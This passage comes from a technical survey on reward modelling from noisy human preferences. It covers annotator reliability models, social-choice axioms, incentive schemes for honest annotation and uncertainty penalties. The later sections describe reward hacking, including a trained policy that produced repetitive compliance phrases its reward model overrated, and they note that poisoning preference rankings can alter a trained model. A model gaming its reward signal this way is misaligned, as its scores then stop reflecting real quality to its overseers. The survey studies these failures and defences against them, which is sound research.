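Bradley-Terry did badly in Shejole and colleagues' main simulations because annotator reliabilities were spread evenly from -1 to 1, which leaves almost no signal in the pooled labels. With 500 annotators, the average reliability differs from zero by only about 0.03, and its sign is random. When reliabilities range from 0 to 1, knowing all of them would save at most about a quarter of the labels on close comparisons. With only four labels per annotator, estimating the reliabilities takes more labels than knowing them would save, which is probably why Bradley-Terry did better when labels were scarce.

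Another simulation kept the total at 25,000 labels on 200 items and raised the number of annotators from 500 to 8,000, which lowered the labels per annotator from 50 to about three. Every method got worse, and Crowd-BT declined much faster than BoRaEM.

For a more realistic test, the team added artificial annotators to the real datasets. In three separate conditions, these annotators chose at random, favoured one side of the screen or gave inverted answers. A fourth condition mixed the three types equally. The team added up to 0.8 artificial annotators for every real one, or 44.4% of the pool. Each artificial annotator had the same expected number of labels as a real one.

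The pooling formula predicts how hard each type should hit Bradley-Terry. If the real annotators are equally reliable and the sides of the screen are random, the pooled labels keep this percentage of the original information about close pairs:

| Artificial share of the pool | Random or one-sided | Reversed | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.1% | 91 | 74 | 85 |
| 28.6% | 71 | 26 | 54 |
| 44.4% | 56 | 2 | 30 |

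Annotators who click at random add noise to the labels, and those who reverse their preferences cancel out correct labels. A model that identified these artificial annotators perfectly could ignore the random labels and flip the reversed ones.

The reported results broadly fit this pattern. On FaceAge, BoRaEM and two other versions of the scaling model held up best, followed by Crowd-BT and FactorBT, while Bradley-Terry and BARP declined substantially. The results appear only as curves, so the exact differences are hard to read. For Passage, the text lists FactorBT both among the robust methods and among those whose performance fell. FactorBT can ignore reversed annotators but cannot use their labels, so it should do worse when they are common.

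Artificial annotators of this kind are easier to detect than most real ones because each follows one rule throughout, has about 61 labels on FaceAge and acts independently. Real annotators may work carefully for an hour and then rush, and coordinated annotators would be even harder to detect.

### Finding the best item with BBQ

Aczel and colleagues tested BBQ, their guessing model, on image-compression methods and on chatbots. They compared the ranking from each bootstrap refit with a reference ranking. "Best item" is the percentage of refits that put the reference's top item first:

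| Dataset | Best item, Bradley-Terry | Best item, Crowd-BT | Best item, BBQ | Tau, Bradley-Terry | Tau, BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUMAINE | 97.4 | 82.7 | 98.5 | 0.902 | 0.903 |
| MT-Bench | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.957 | 0.968 |
| WD | 100 | 99.3 | 100 | 0.946 | 0.936 |
| HiFiC | 100 | 98.6 | 100 | 0.929 | 0.953 |
| ConHa | 57.3 | 66.6 | 77.1 | 0.911 | 0.927 |
| IHQ, all annotators | 75.3 | 85.5 | 99.3 | 0.921 | 0.921 |
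| IHQ, screened | 98.9 | 97.2 | 99.9 | 0.921 | 0.920 |
| IHQ, unscreened | 23.6 | 32.4 | 61.4 | 0.837 | 0.843 |

The full rankings hardly differ. Where BBQ has the higher tau, it orders at most about one more pair correctly than Bradley-Terry on average. On WD, it gets about two more of the 435 pairs wrong. The large differences all concern the top item, and on IHQ most of BBQ's advantage there disappears with a tighter prior on the rewards, as the prior-sensitivity table showed.

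The reference rankings also limit what the test can show. For MT-Bench, WD, HiFiC and ConHa, the reference is the ranking fitted to the full dataset, so the test measures stability, and a method that made the same mistake every time would get a perfect score. For HUMAINE and IHQ, the references are published leaderboards, although the organisation that collected the HUMAINE data also runs the HUMAINE leaderboard. Aczel and colleagues urge caution about WD and HiFiC, where the original studies chose each comparison based on earlier answers.

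On IHQ, adding the 62 unscreened annotators to the 50 who had passed tests of eyesight and screen quality doubled the data but lowered Bradley-Terry's success at finding the best item from 98.9% to 75.3%. BBQ's success rate barely changed. Plain Bradley-Terry on the screened half did almost as well as BBQ on all the data, with the same tau, so for this task a short vision test was about as effective as a reliability model. Text annotation has no equally simple test, though gold questions serve a similar purpose.

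BBQ's estimates of annotators' reliability correlate with their agreement with the final ranking, at 0.55 among the screened annotators and 0.72 among the others. This is weak evidence that the estimates measure how careful annotators are, because the model computes them from much the same agreement. Li and colleagues checked BARCW's weights against a more independent standard, the football experts' later prediction accuracy.

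Pooling labels from all annotators shrinks the estimated gap between two items when some annotators guess. BBQ's intervals were tested on two equally good items, which could not reveal this shrinkage because a gap of zero stays at zero. If half the annotators guess and the true gap is 2, plain Bradley-Terry with 10,000 labels gives a 95% interval of about 0.76 to 0.84, well below the true gap. A useful calibration test would therefore include items of unequal quality and annotators of differing reliability.

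Two of the three researchers worked for Mabyduck, a company that sells ranking and annotator-quality evaluation based on Bradley-Terry models. Mabyduck also paid for the study that produced IHQ, the dataset where BBQ's lead is largest. The paper discloses both facts. The dataset is public, so others can repeat the analysis.

### Is the right order enough?

The best argument for simple likelihoods is that some uses of a reward model, such as picking the best of many generated responses, only require it to rank responses correctly. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, call this property order consistency, meaning that a response with a higher true reward than another also has a higher predicted reward.

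Sun and colleagues' main assumption about annotators is that they label more accurately when the reward gap is larger. A randomly assigned pool without reversed annotators satisfies this, even if its members differ. The paper also describes annotators who choose with complete consistency but each have their own bias about every response. If those biases follow a Gumbel distribution, this is the latent-score version of Bradley-Terry, so Bradley-Terry can describe differences between people without a parameter for each person.

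Their formal guarantee requires a reward model that agrees with more than 85% of the noisy labels, which is rarely possible with human data. When annotators agree with each other 73% of the time, a common rate, at most about 84% of labels are right, and no reward model can be expected to agree with a larger share. The practical argument doesn't depend on this threshold, but it does depend on how the reward model is used. RLHF with a drift penalty uses the size of the reward gap between two responses as well as its sign. If both responses are equally likely under the reference model and the penalty weight $\tau$ is 1, a gap of 2 makes the better one 7.4 times as likely as the other after training, while the shrunken gap of 0.80 makes it only 2.2 times as likely.

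Sun and colleagues compared training methods in more than 12,000 runs, with six language models and prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They used an existing reward model in place of human annotators, with between 5% and 38% of labels wrong. They trained new reward models on these labels, used the new models to pick the best of 500 responses, and scored the picks with the original reward model.

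The alternative to Bradley-Terry was a classifier that takes one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. Its log-odds serve as the reward. This works because a better response is more likely to win against a random opponent. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, but the classifier's performance fell less as errors increased. At a fixed, moderate label accuracy, the classifier did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. Human preference labels usually contain more than 10% errors, so these results favour the simpler classifier over Bradley-Terry.

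Every run used a single noise level for all labels, so all annotators were equally reliable. The experiments show that reward models can learn from uniformly noisy labels, but not whether a reliability model would help when some annotators are more reliable than others.

Generating more varied responses may be a cheaper way to improve labels than finding annotators with a higher $\beta$. In an example with normally distributed rewards, 67.5% of labels are correct when the annotators' $\beta$ times the standard deviation of the rewards is 1, and 77.8% when it is 2, so increasing either by the same factor helps equally. Comparing responses to different prompts can add variety, and it improved the reward models, especially when responses to the same prompt were similar. However, the simulated annotator could score any response on a single scale, while people may find it harder to compare responses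 to unrelated prompts, such as a poem and an answer about tax.

### Majority rules and what they guarantee

Social choice theorists study how groups can combine their members' preferences, and they judge methods by axioms. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers A to B, the group ranking puts A above B. Condorcet consistency requires that if one response beats every other in majority votes, it comes first. Pairwise majority consistency extends this to a full ranking. If one ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the method must return it.

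Standard RLHF violates the majority axioms when many annotators label each pair, because Bradley-Terry then ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count. In the earlier example, three of the five annotators ranked B first, but B lost to R. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that Borda-like methods are vulnerable to clone effects, where adding similar options changes the winner. The example fits if G is a slightly worse copy of R, because R then gets extra wins by beating G. Near-copies are common when one language model writes all the responses.

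Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, show that RLHF satisfies Condorcet and pairwise majority consistency if each pair has at most one label, or if the developer first reduces several labels to a majority vote. In the example, B wins the majority vote against both R and G, so it comes first. They argue that real datasets often have one label per pair, which would help explain why RLHF works well in practice.

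The "majority" in this result is the majority of recorded labels, so with one label per pair it is one person's answer, even if that person was careless. If three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and a Bradley-Terry annotator labels each pair once, the best response wins both of its comparisons 64% of the time. Another response wins both of its comparisons 23% of the time, and the axiom then requires the reward model to put that response first. In the remaining cases, the labels form a cycle, so there is no majority winner. With only two responses per prompt, the axiom requires only that the reward model agree with the label.

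Majority voting also discards the size of the majority, so votes of 51 to 49 and 100 to 0 both become a single win. If B never loses, only the prior or the length of training limits its lead in estimated reward. A developer who wants to estimate the average reward across people would need the discarded information.

How often cycles occur depends on the number of responses. Xiao and colleagues cite a result that, with three annotators, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes a similar result for a growing pool of annotators. Cycles are uncommon in short lists. When a large group ranks three responses at random, a cycle occurs about 9% of the time, and shared preferences usually lower that figure.

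Restricting the form of the reward function creates a more serious problem. According to *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), Bradley-Terry with unrestricted rewards satisfies Pareto optimality because the Borda count does. But Micha (2025) reports, in a talk abstract with the same title, that Bradley-Terry can violate both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency when the reward must be a linear function of features.

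A small example shows how. Everyone slightly prefers accurate answers, but 90% of people care mainly that answers are long and 10% that they are short. The training data contain two kinds of comparison:

- One answer is less accurate by 1 unit and longer by 3. It wins 90% of the time.
- One answer is less accurate by 1 unit and shorter by 5. It wins 10% of the time.

The reward gaps that match these rates are 2.2 and -2.2, so the weights must satisfy

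$$-w_{\text{accuracy}} + 3\,w_{\text{length}} = 2.2, \qquad -w_{\text{accuracy}} - 5\,w_{\text{length}} = -2.2.$$

The solution is $w_{\text{length}} = 0.55$ and $w_{\text{accuracy}} = -0.55$, so the reward model penalises accuracy although no annotator does. Even if 1% of the training comparisons were between equally long answers and every annotator chose the more accurate one, the accuracy weight would still be close to -0.5. The error comes from fitting one linear function to two opposed groups, and it would remain if every annotator were perfectly careful.

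Micha describes a rule, leximax Copeland, that satisfies both axioms. It counts how many other responses each response beats in majority votes and adds Pareto optimality as a constraint. Xiao and colleagues follow the same Copeland principle in their majority-vote version of RLHF. They also propose a criterion of fairness between groups, group preference matching, which RLHF fails. All of these results concern how faithfully a method treats the preferences it receives. They don't cover annotator reliability, which is modeled separately to estimate which labels express a preference at all.

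### Making Plackett-Luce robust without annotator parameters

A developer who has rankings but no annotator identifiers can still protect the fit against wrong labels. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, train a language model directly on rankings, as DPO does on pairs, but assume that a share $\rho$ of the probability may belong to a different ranking from the observed one. They minimise the loss for the worst possible case:

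$$L_{\text{robust}} = (1-\rho)\,L_{\text{PL}}(\text{observed ranking}) + \rho\,\max_{\text{rankings}} L_{\text{PL}}.$$

Wu and colleagues prove that the worst ranking is always the current scores sorted from lowest to highest, so finding the maximum takes a single sort instead of a search through every order. If A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the observed ranking A, B, C has a loss of 0.72 and the worst ranking, C, B, A, has a loss of 3.72. At $\rho = 0.1$, the robust loss is 1.02.

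When there are only two responses and the model agrees with the label, the loss is the same as for a soft label of $1-\rho$, which stops the gap from growing beyond 2.2 at $\rho = 0.1$. If the model disagrees with the label, the observed ranking is already the worst one, so the label keeps its full weight. The method limits the damage from label noise by keeping all gaps small, whereas a guessing or reversal model gives little weight to labels that contradict a large gap.

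Suppose 60% of labels favour A. The ordinary fit gives a reward gap of 0.41, and the robust fit at $\rho = 0.1$ gives 0.16. If only 55% favour A, the robust gap is exactly zero. Pooling careless annotators already shrinks gaps, and the robust loss shrinks them further. It therefore protects against overconfidence but does not recover the true scale.

Wu and colleagues report that the method largely preserves performance on clean labels and helps most when noise corrupts the top of the ranking. The method also makes longer lists more useful when a reward model ranks new responses during training, according to both the reward model and a GPT-4 judge. They use one $\rho$ for all annotators. With annotator identifiers, a developer could set a larger $\rho$ for less reliable annotators, but the loss cannot be used to estimate their reliability.

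### A test protocol

A fair test needs stronger baselines than Bradley-Terry with default settings. The IHQ results suggest using Bradley-Terry with a well-chosen prior and Bradley-Terry fitted only to labels from screened annotators. A third baseline is a noise-aware model with one error rate for everyone. RE-PO achieved much of its improvement with a single shared rate, so only the gain over this baseline can count as a benefit of estimating each annotator's reliability separately. Shuffling the annotator identifiers and refitting is a useful control, because any improvement that remains does not depend on who gave which label.

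The held-out labels should come from people whose judgement the developer has independent reason to trust, such as experts who have enough time and answer repeated questions consistently. Ordinary held-out labels contain the same shared biases as the training data, so a reward model that has learned to favour long answers scores higher because of it. Detecting small gains requires many trusted labels. If two reward models disagree on 10% of pairs and one is two percentage points more accurate, detecting the difference with 80% probability takes about 2,000 trusted pairs.

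The developer should first run the test on the real labels without added noise, to see how much the extra parameters help or hurt. The developer can then replace 10%, 20% and 40% of the annotators with artificial ones. Artificial annotators usually give random, one-sided or reversed answers, but at least two other types matter for language models. Some should share a bias, such as always choosing the longer answer. Others should work on only one topic, to test the effect of non-random assignment.

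The developer should vary the number of labels per annotator separately from the total. With 20,000 labels, the developer could compare 4,000 annotators with five labels each, 400 with fifty and 100 with two hundred. This shows how many labels per annotator are needed before estimating reliability helps. If the estimated reliabilities vary little, the formula for wasted labels may already show that the possible gain is too small to justify the work.

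Different questions call for different measures:

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Does the method find the best item? | How often its top item matches a trusted reference |
| Is the order right? | Kendall's tau, or accuracy on trusted pairs |
| Does it avoid large mistakes? | Accuracy weighted by the true difference |
| Are the reward gaps the right size? | Predicted probabilities against trusted annotators' choices |
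| Are the intervals honest? | How often they contain the true gap in simulations |
| Do reliabilities measure care? | Correlation with repeated or gold questions left out of the fit |
| Is the language model better? | Human win rate, corrected for length |

The last comparison needs care because reliability models change the scale of the rewards. If a developer trains two language models with the same drift penalty, the one whose reward model gives larger reward gaps will move further from the reference model and may win for that reason alone. Choosing the best of many responses with each reward model avoids this problem because it depends only on the order of the rewards. For full RLHF, the developer should tune the penalty separately for each reward model and compare language models that have drifted equally far.

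## Guarding against annotators and policies that game the model

Simulated annotators in noise experiments follow fixed rules, but real annotators can respond to how the developer pays them and uses their answers. They may click without reading to save effort, exaggerate to pull the result their way, or coordinate their answers with others. The policy can also game the reward model by learning to write responses that the reward model overrates. Incentives and careful assignment help prevent gaming by annotators, while measures of uncertainty help prevent it by the policy.

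### When annotators coordinate

Reliability models catch random clickers and lone saboteurs, because honest annotators agree with each other more often than with either. A group that coordinates creates a consensus of its own. Suppose seven annotators label the same pairs. Four are honest, and each independently picks the better response 80% of the time. The other three have agreed to pick the worse response every time. Two honest annotators then agree on 68% of pairs, the three always agree with each other, and an honest annotator agrees with any of the three on 20%. Two solutions fit these labels equally well:

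| Solution | Accuracy of the four | Accuracy of the three | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 80% | 0% | 46% |
| Mirror image | 20% | 100% | 54% |

This is the sign ambiguity of reliability models. The usual rule assumes that annotators are right more often than wrong on average, but here it selects the false solution, in which the model treats the three saboteurs as perfectly accurate and reverses the labels of the four honest annotators. This happens even though the saboteurs are outnumbered, because they are perfectly consistent while honest annotators make independent mistakes. With only two saboteurs, average accuracy in the true solution would be 53%, and the rule would select it correctly.

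Such a group needs a large share of the annotators only on the pairs it targets. If annotators can choose their own tasks, the group can gather on those pairs. If the developer instead randomly assigns five annotators to each pair, a group that makes up 5% of a large workforce has a majority on about 0.1% of pairs. Random assignment protects less when each pair gets one label, because the group then decides 5% of pairs.

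A reliability model also fails when an annotator labels most pairs accurately but deliberately mislabels a few. Suppose someone labels 200 pairs, picking the worse response on five pairs about one topic and labelling the rest with 90% accuracy. Their expected accuracy falls to 87.75%. The drop is about one standard error, so their estimated reliability stays high. If three people do this on the same five pairs, and two honest annotators with 90% accuracy label those pairs correctly, the model gives each wrong answer a probability of 82%. Researchers have shown that poisoning a small share of preference rankings can change the behaviour of the language model trained on them.

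### Exaggerating to move the result

Annotators who care about the final language model may misreport even if they work carefully. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which annotators report probabilities instead of votes. One annotator gives response A a probability of 0.6, and all the others give it 0.2. The aggregation rule takes the lowest probability anyone gives each response and rescales the results to sum to 1. If everyone is honest, A gets 1/3. If the first annotator reports 13/15 instead, A gets 0.6, which is what that annotator wanted.

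This rule is unusually easy to manipulate. With ten annotators and a plain average, the same person could raise A's probability only from 0.24 to 0.28. But standard methods also give people a reason to misreport, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* points out for RLHF's implicit Borda count. In the earlier example with responses B, R and G, R gets the higher reward although three of the five annotators prefer B. If two of those three falsely rank R last, R's share of wins falls from 70% to 50%, and B leads with 60%. Repeating the comparisons would not expose them, because they can give the same false ranking each time.

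### Why paying for reliability rewards conformity

A developer might pay annotators according to their estimated reliability to discourage careless work. Without independent answers to check against, however, that estimate measures agreement with the fitted rewards. Those rewards come from everyone's labels, so annotators earn more by predicting what others will say.

*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluator who thinks a submission is weak but expects most colleagues to call nearly everything acceptable. Suppose, for example, that 90% of responses are acceptable and each annotator's impression is right 80% of the time. An annotator who gets a bad impression of a response should still believe there is a 0.69 probability that it is acceptable and a 0.62 probability that a colleague will call it acceptable. Reporting the bad impression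 honestly would therefore match the colleague only 38% of the time. Paying annotators for agreement makes them withhold the rare warnings that a developer most needs, even when all annotators have the same tastes. If tastes differ, it also pushes honest annotators in the minority to imitate the majority.

### Gold questions as a basis for pay

Gold questions let the developer reward accuracy instead. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) analyse a simple contract under which the developer pays a bonus if the annotator's estimated effort passes a threshold. The annotator chooses how much effort to make, and the developer, who can't see it, estimates it from $n$ gold questions. Effort acts as the reliability parameter in the guessing or the scaling model.

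Adding gold questions helps less than it would in an ordinary statistical test. When people don't react to a test, its error rate can fall exponentially with the number of questions, $n$. But annotators adjust their effort to the gold questions, and the developer's loss compared with observing effort directly falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$. Going from 100 gold questions to 400 cuts this loss by a factor of about 2.3. The analysis assumes that annotators dislike risk and that each extra bit of effort is more burdensome than the last.

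According to the theory, gold questions should have highly certain answers, since even careful people disagree about close comparisons. They should also look like ordinary questions, because annotators who recognise them can try hard only on those. In experiments on the recruitment platform Prolific, questions chosen this way revealed annotators' behaviour better than the usual attention checks, which tell people to give a particular answer. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) also models annotation as a contract with someone who chooses how much effort to make.

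Gold questions take expert time, and the developer has to replace them if annotators share the answers. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes an alternative to gold questions for checking unpaid users, which takes less effort. The developer shows users responses from two language models, one known to be better than the other, and treats a preference for the better model's responses as a sign of careful annotation. This works only on average, since the weaker model sometimes writes the better answer, and some users may prefer its style.

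None of these checks stops an annotator who is dishonest about only one topic. If that topic makes up 2.5% of the work and the developer picks ten gold questions at random, there is a 78% chance that none of them covers it. The developer should therefore write gold questions specifically for sensitive topics.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction pays people based on how their reports compare with other people's, without using trusted answers. The payment rule has to make honest reporting more profitable than guessing what is popular.

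Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed such a rule for pairwise comparisons. Suppose you compare A with B, one colleague compares a third response C with B, and another compares C with A. The rule gives you a bonus if your answer has the same direction as the first colleague's and a penalty if it has the same direction as the second's:

$$\text{payment} = s_i s_j - s_i s_k,$$

where each $s$ is 1 if the annotator prefers the first response named and -1 otherwise. If you honestly prefer A to B, then A is probably good and B probably bad, so C is more likely to beat B than to beat A. When all orders of the three are equally likely and everyone is right 80% of the time, an honest answer earns 0.24 on average and a dishonest one loses 0.24. If everyone always gives the answer 1, they all earn nothing.

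The proof assumes that people want to maximise their average payment and that no response looks better than another in advance. It covers the Bradley-Terry, Thurstone and Mallows models. On datasets of sushi preferences and music listening, which fit the assumptions only roughly, annotators still had a stronger incentive to answer honestly than dishonestly. The method can require up to six times as many comparisons, because both responses in a pair must also be compared with a third. It does not work for prompts with only two responses.

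The guarantee is also limited because it compares honesty only with cases in which all annotators follow the same strategy, such as reversing what they see. Annotators who agree beforehand on a fixed ranking of three responses earn 2/3 per comparison on average, almost three times as much as honest ones.

*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* extends the approach to whole rankings with a simpler payment, the number of pairs on which an annotator agrees with a colleague minus the number on which they disagree. Paying for agreement can work here because, before an annotator reads two responses, neither is more likely to be the better one. An annotator who is right 80% of the time therefore expects an honest choice to match an equally accurate colleague's 68% of the time. The paper proves that honesty gives a better chance of reaching any given payment level, so the result also holds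 for people who dislike risk or only need a minimum score to be rehired. It allows for annotators who differ in how noisy they are. In tests on simulated rankings and the sushi data, payments tracked report quality better than those of the other methods tested.

Annotators could still agree on one ranking and all report it. The proposed defence is to shuffle and rephrase the responses for each annotator, so that "the second response" means something different to everyone, but this doesn't hide a response's length. Annotators who always rank the longer response higher agree on every pair and earn 1 per pair, compared with 0.36 for the honest annotators above. The assumption about what people know in advance can fail for the same reason. If everyone knows that the longer response is better in 90% of comparisons, an annotator whose impression favours the shorter one does better by naming the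 longer one.

### Aggregation rules that make honesty pay

If annotators want to steer the language model, the developer can charge them for their influence. Park and colleagues adapt the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism from auction theory to do this. The aggregate minimises the total distance to everyone's reports, and each annotator pays for the extra distance their participation causes the others.

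Suppose three annotators give response A probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the distance is the squared difference, so the aggregate is the average. If the first annotator is honest, the average is 0.33. Its distance from their view is 0.071, and they pay 0.036 for moving the average away from the others' views, for a total of 0.107. If they report 1.0, the average of 0.47 is closer to their view, but the payment rises to 0.142 and the total to 0.160. With this payment, each annotator does best when the total distance for everyone is smallest, so honesty is best whatever the others report.

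That is true of one person acting alone. Suppose four annotators' honest reports are 0.6, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Honest reporting gives each of the first two a total cost of 0.053. If both report 0.8 instead, that falls to 0.040, because each one's exaggeration makes the other's influence look less harmful. The mechanism also requires annotators to value the result in money and accept charges, which Park and colleagues suggest a government or a large technology company might impose. Their experiments test personalised and aggregated reward models, not the payment rule. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) studies similar payments for annotators who report only pairwise preferences.

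An aggregation rule is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing methods for diverse annotators are not strategyproof. In one example, each response has two features, which could be accuracy and warmth. One annotator cares only about accuracy and the other only about warmth. Response A scores 0.5 on both features, while response B scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on warmth. A has the higher average reward across the two annotators, 0.5 against 0.375. But if the first annotator pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like accuracy, the method picks B, and that annotator's reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75. In the worst case, a single annotator who misreports can make the learned policy almost arbitrarily bad.

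Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, with $k$ annotators, any strategyproof method can end up with only $1/k$ of the best possible average reward. Their proof uses a classic voting theorem that such a method must either follow one fixed annotator or choose between two fixed options. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) reports a similar limit for methods that return a full ranking. With five or more items and an even number of annotators, no strategyproof rule can both treat all annotators equally and respect every unanimous preference.

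Restricting the problem can avoid the worst case. Kleine Buening and colleagues fit linear reward weights to each annotator's labels separately, take the median of each weight across annotators, and choose the policy that does best under the least favourable weights consistent with the data. Suppose five annotators' weights for length are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If the last annotator mislabels so that their weight becomes 100, the median stays at 0.5, but the average jumps from 0.54 to 20.4. The gain from misreporting shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ the number of labels per annotator, so this guarantees nothing with 4,000 features and 50 labels each. The paper has no experiments, and its proof assumes that a policy can adjust every feature independently, which is rarely possible with text because a more detailed answer is usually longer.

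Other work accepts weaker guarantees or uses randomness. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) limits how much people can gain by misreporting, but doesn't remove the incentive. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies several strategyproof rules, including random dictatorship, which picks one participant at random and follows their preferences. Participants can't gain by lying, because a report counts only if its author is picked, but the result ignores everyone else's preferences.

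Paid annotators with no stake in the language model are more likely to save effort than to misreport their preferences strategically, and gold questions address low effort at moderate cost. Truthful aggregation matters more when the people who give feedback also use the system or belong to an organised group.

### When the policy exploits the reward model

A policy can game a reward model even when annotators label honestly. The model can fit its data well and still fail as a training target, because training pushes the policy toward responses with extreme rewards, where errors are most likely to be large and positive. In their survey, Liu and colleagues describe this problem, usually called reward hacking or over-optimisation, as making decisions under a misspecified model.

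Selecting the highest-scoring response is enough to produce an inflated score. Suppose a language model writes equally good responses and the reward model's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest score will be too high by about 0.9 with 16 candidates and 1.6 with 1,000.

*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns et al., 2024) shows an extreme case of a policy gaming its reward model. After long training, the policy was asked for an example of a company that gives back to the community, and its answer repeated phrases about ensuring compliance, integrity and quality. The reward model used in training scored the answer 7.1, while a larger reference model scored it -0.9.

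A developer can make such responses less attractive by subtracting a multiple of the posterior standard deviation $s$ from the average reward $\mu$:

$$\tilde r = \mu - k\,s.$$

Suppose response A has an average reward of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 1.0, because most of the evidence comes from one annotator whose reliability is uncertain. Response B has an average of 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, based on many labels from several well-measured annotators. A wins on average reward, but subtracting $k = 1$ standard deviation gives A a score of 1.0 and B a score of 1.3, so B wins. B wins for any $k$ above 0.625.

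If the posterior is exactly right and the two rewards are independent, A is still better with probability 0.69, so the penalty gives up some expected reward. Choosing the candidate with the highest average would then maximize expected reward, however many candidates there were. The penalty can still be worthwhile because a neural network's posterior is only approximate, especially on unfamiliar text, and because a terrible answer may do more harm than a slightly better one does good.

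### Ensembles and Bayesian reward models

The first widely studied measure of uncertainty was disagreement within an ensemble of reward models trained separately on the same data. Coste and colleagues compared three ways to combine the models' rewards: the average, the minimum, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. The last two, which are more cautious, reduced over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that ensembles helped, but that a policy can still exploit mistakes that all the models share.

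Full ensembles require a lot of computing resources, so later researchers trained only small add-on matrices called LoRA adapters and left the rest of the network unchanged. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) tested such an ensemble on summarisation. Optimising its average reward still led to significant over-optimisation, which an uncertainty penalty eliminated. The penalised policy scored better on the reference model but worse on the ensemble, possibly because the penalty also discouraged good responses that were unfamiliar.

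Yang and colleagues instead estimated uncertainty from a single reward model, which they trained with LoRA in the usual way. They then applied the Laplace approximation to the adapter weights. This gives a normal distribution over each response's reward, with larger variance for responses unlike the training data.

In the experiment, a reference reward model with 7 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, labelled pairs of responses. A reward model with 70 million parameters learned from these labels, then chose among responses from a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, which wrote 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Without a penalty, the reference model's score for the chosen response first rose with the number of candidates and then fell. The uncertainty penalty improved the results considerably. Subtracting a multiple of the variance worked about as well as subtracting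 a multiple of the standard deviation, and perhaps slightly better with fewer candidates.

Yang and colleagues tested the penalty when choosing among responses, not in reinforcement learning. One reference model produced all the labels, so the variance did not include uncertainty about annotators. They also combined the method with ensembles, using a formula that treats the members' errors as independent. With five members, the formula shrinks the standard deviation by a factor of 2.2, even if the members make the same mistakes and the true uncertainty hardly shrinks.

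### Distributional pessimism

Later work asks how large the penalty should be. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, start from the whole distribution of a response's reward. They imagine an adversary who can make this distribution worse, but pays a price for moving it far from the estimate. The resulting reward is

$$\tilde r = -\tau \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\tau}\big],$$

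where $\tau$ is the weight of RLHF's drift penalty. For a normal distribution this equals $\mu - s^2/(2\tau)$. In the two-response example, A wins narrowly at $\tau = 1$ (1.50 against 1.48), and B wins at $\tau = 0.5$ (1.46 against 1.00). When $\tau$ is very large, the formula gives the average, and when it is close to 0, the minimum, so all three ensemble rules are special cases.

The normal version can be too pessimistic. Suppose eight of ten ensemble members give a response a reward of 3 and two give it -1. At $\tau = 0.25$, the full formula gives -0.6, but the normal version gives -3.5, far below any member's prediction. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the normal version for small ensembles because they contain too little information about the shape of the distribution. With five members, even the variance estimate is uncertain by about 71%.

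The paper acknowledges that using the same $\tau$ for the adversary and the drift penalty is a simplification. Its other derivation, which averages over the uncertainty without an adversary, gives a bonus of $s^2/(2\tau)$ instead of a penalty. The case for lowering uncertain rewards therefore rests on wanting protection against errors, not on the mathematics alone. The paper has no experiments on trained language models, and it stresses that the penalty is useful only if the estimated uncertainty matches the real errors.

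Several other projects apply the penalty in different places:

- *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises responses whose features lie far from the average of those the language model gave before RLHF. This average also provides the fixed point of comparison that cautious rules need.
- *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts an uncertainty estimate when choosing the best of many responses. It trains the estimate only on school mathematics problems and tests it on harder mathematics and on general reasoning.
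- *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) adds pessimism to DPO, which otherwise favours a slightly higher estimate even if it is far less certain.
- *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) uses a variational method to infer a posterior over the reward from a few examples supplied with the prompt.

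*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) comes closest to using annotator reliability. It lowers the reward to account for uncertainty in both the reward model and the preferences. Earlier methods modelled preference uncertainty when learning the reward but ignored it when training the policy.

The choice of likelihood also affects how much error a policy can exploit. Some developers replace the reward model with one that predicts each preference directly, which can represent cyclic preferences. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) analyses an example in which a single reward function explains the preferences. With $K$ responses, the upper bound on the direct model's error is larger than the reward model's by a factor of order $\sqrt{K}$, or roughly 3 for nine responses, because the direct model learns each pair separately instead of pooling the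 comparisons.

### Errors that every annotator shares

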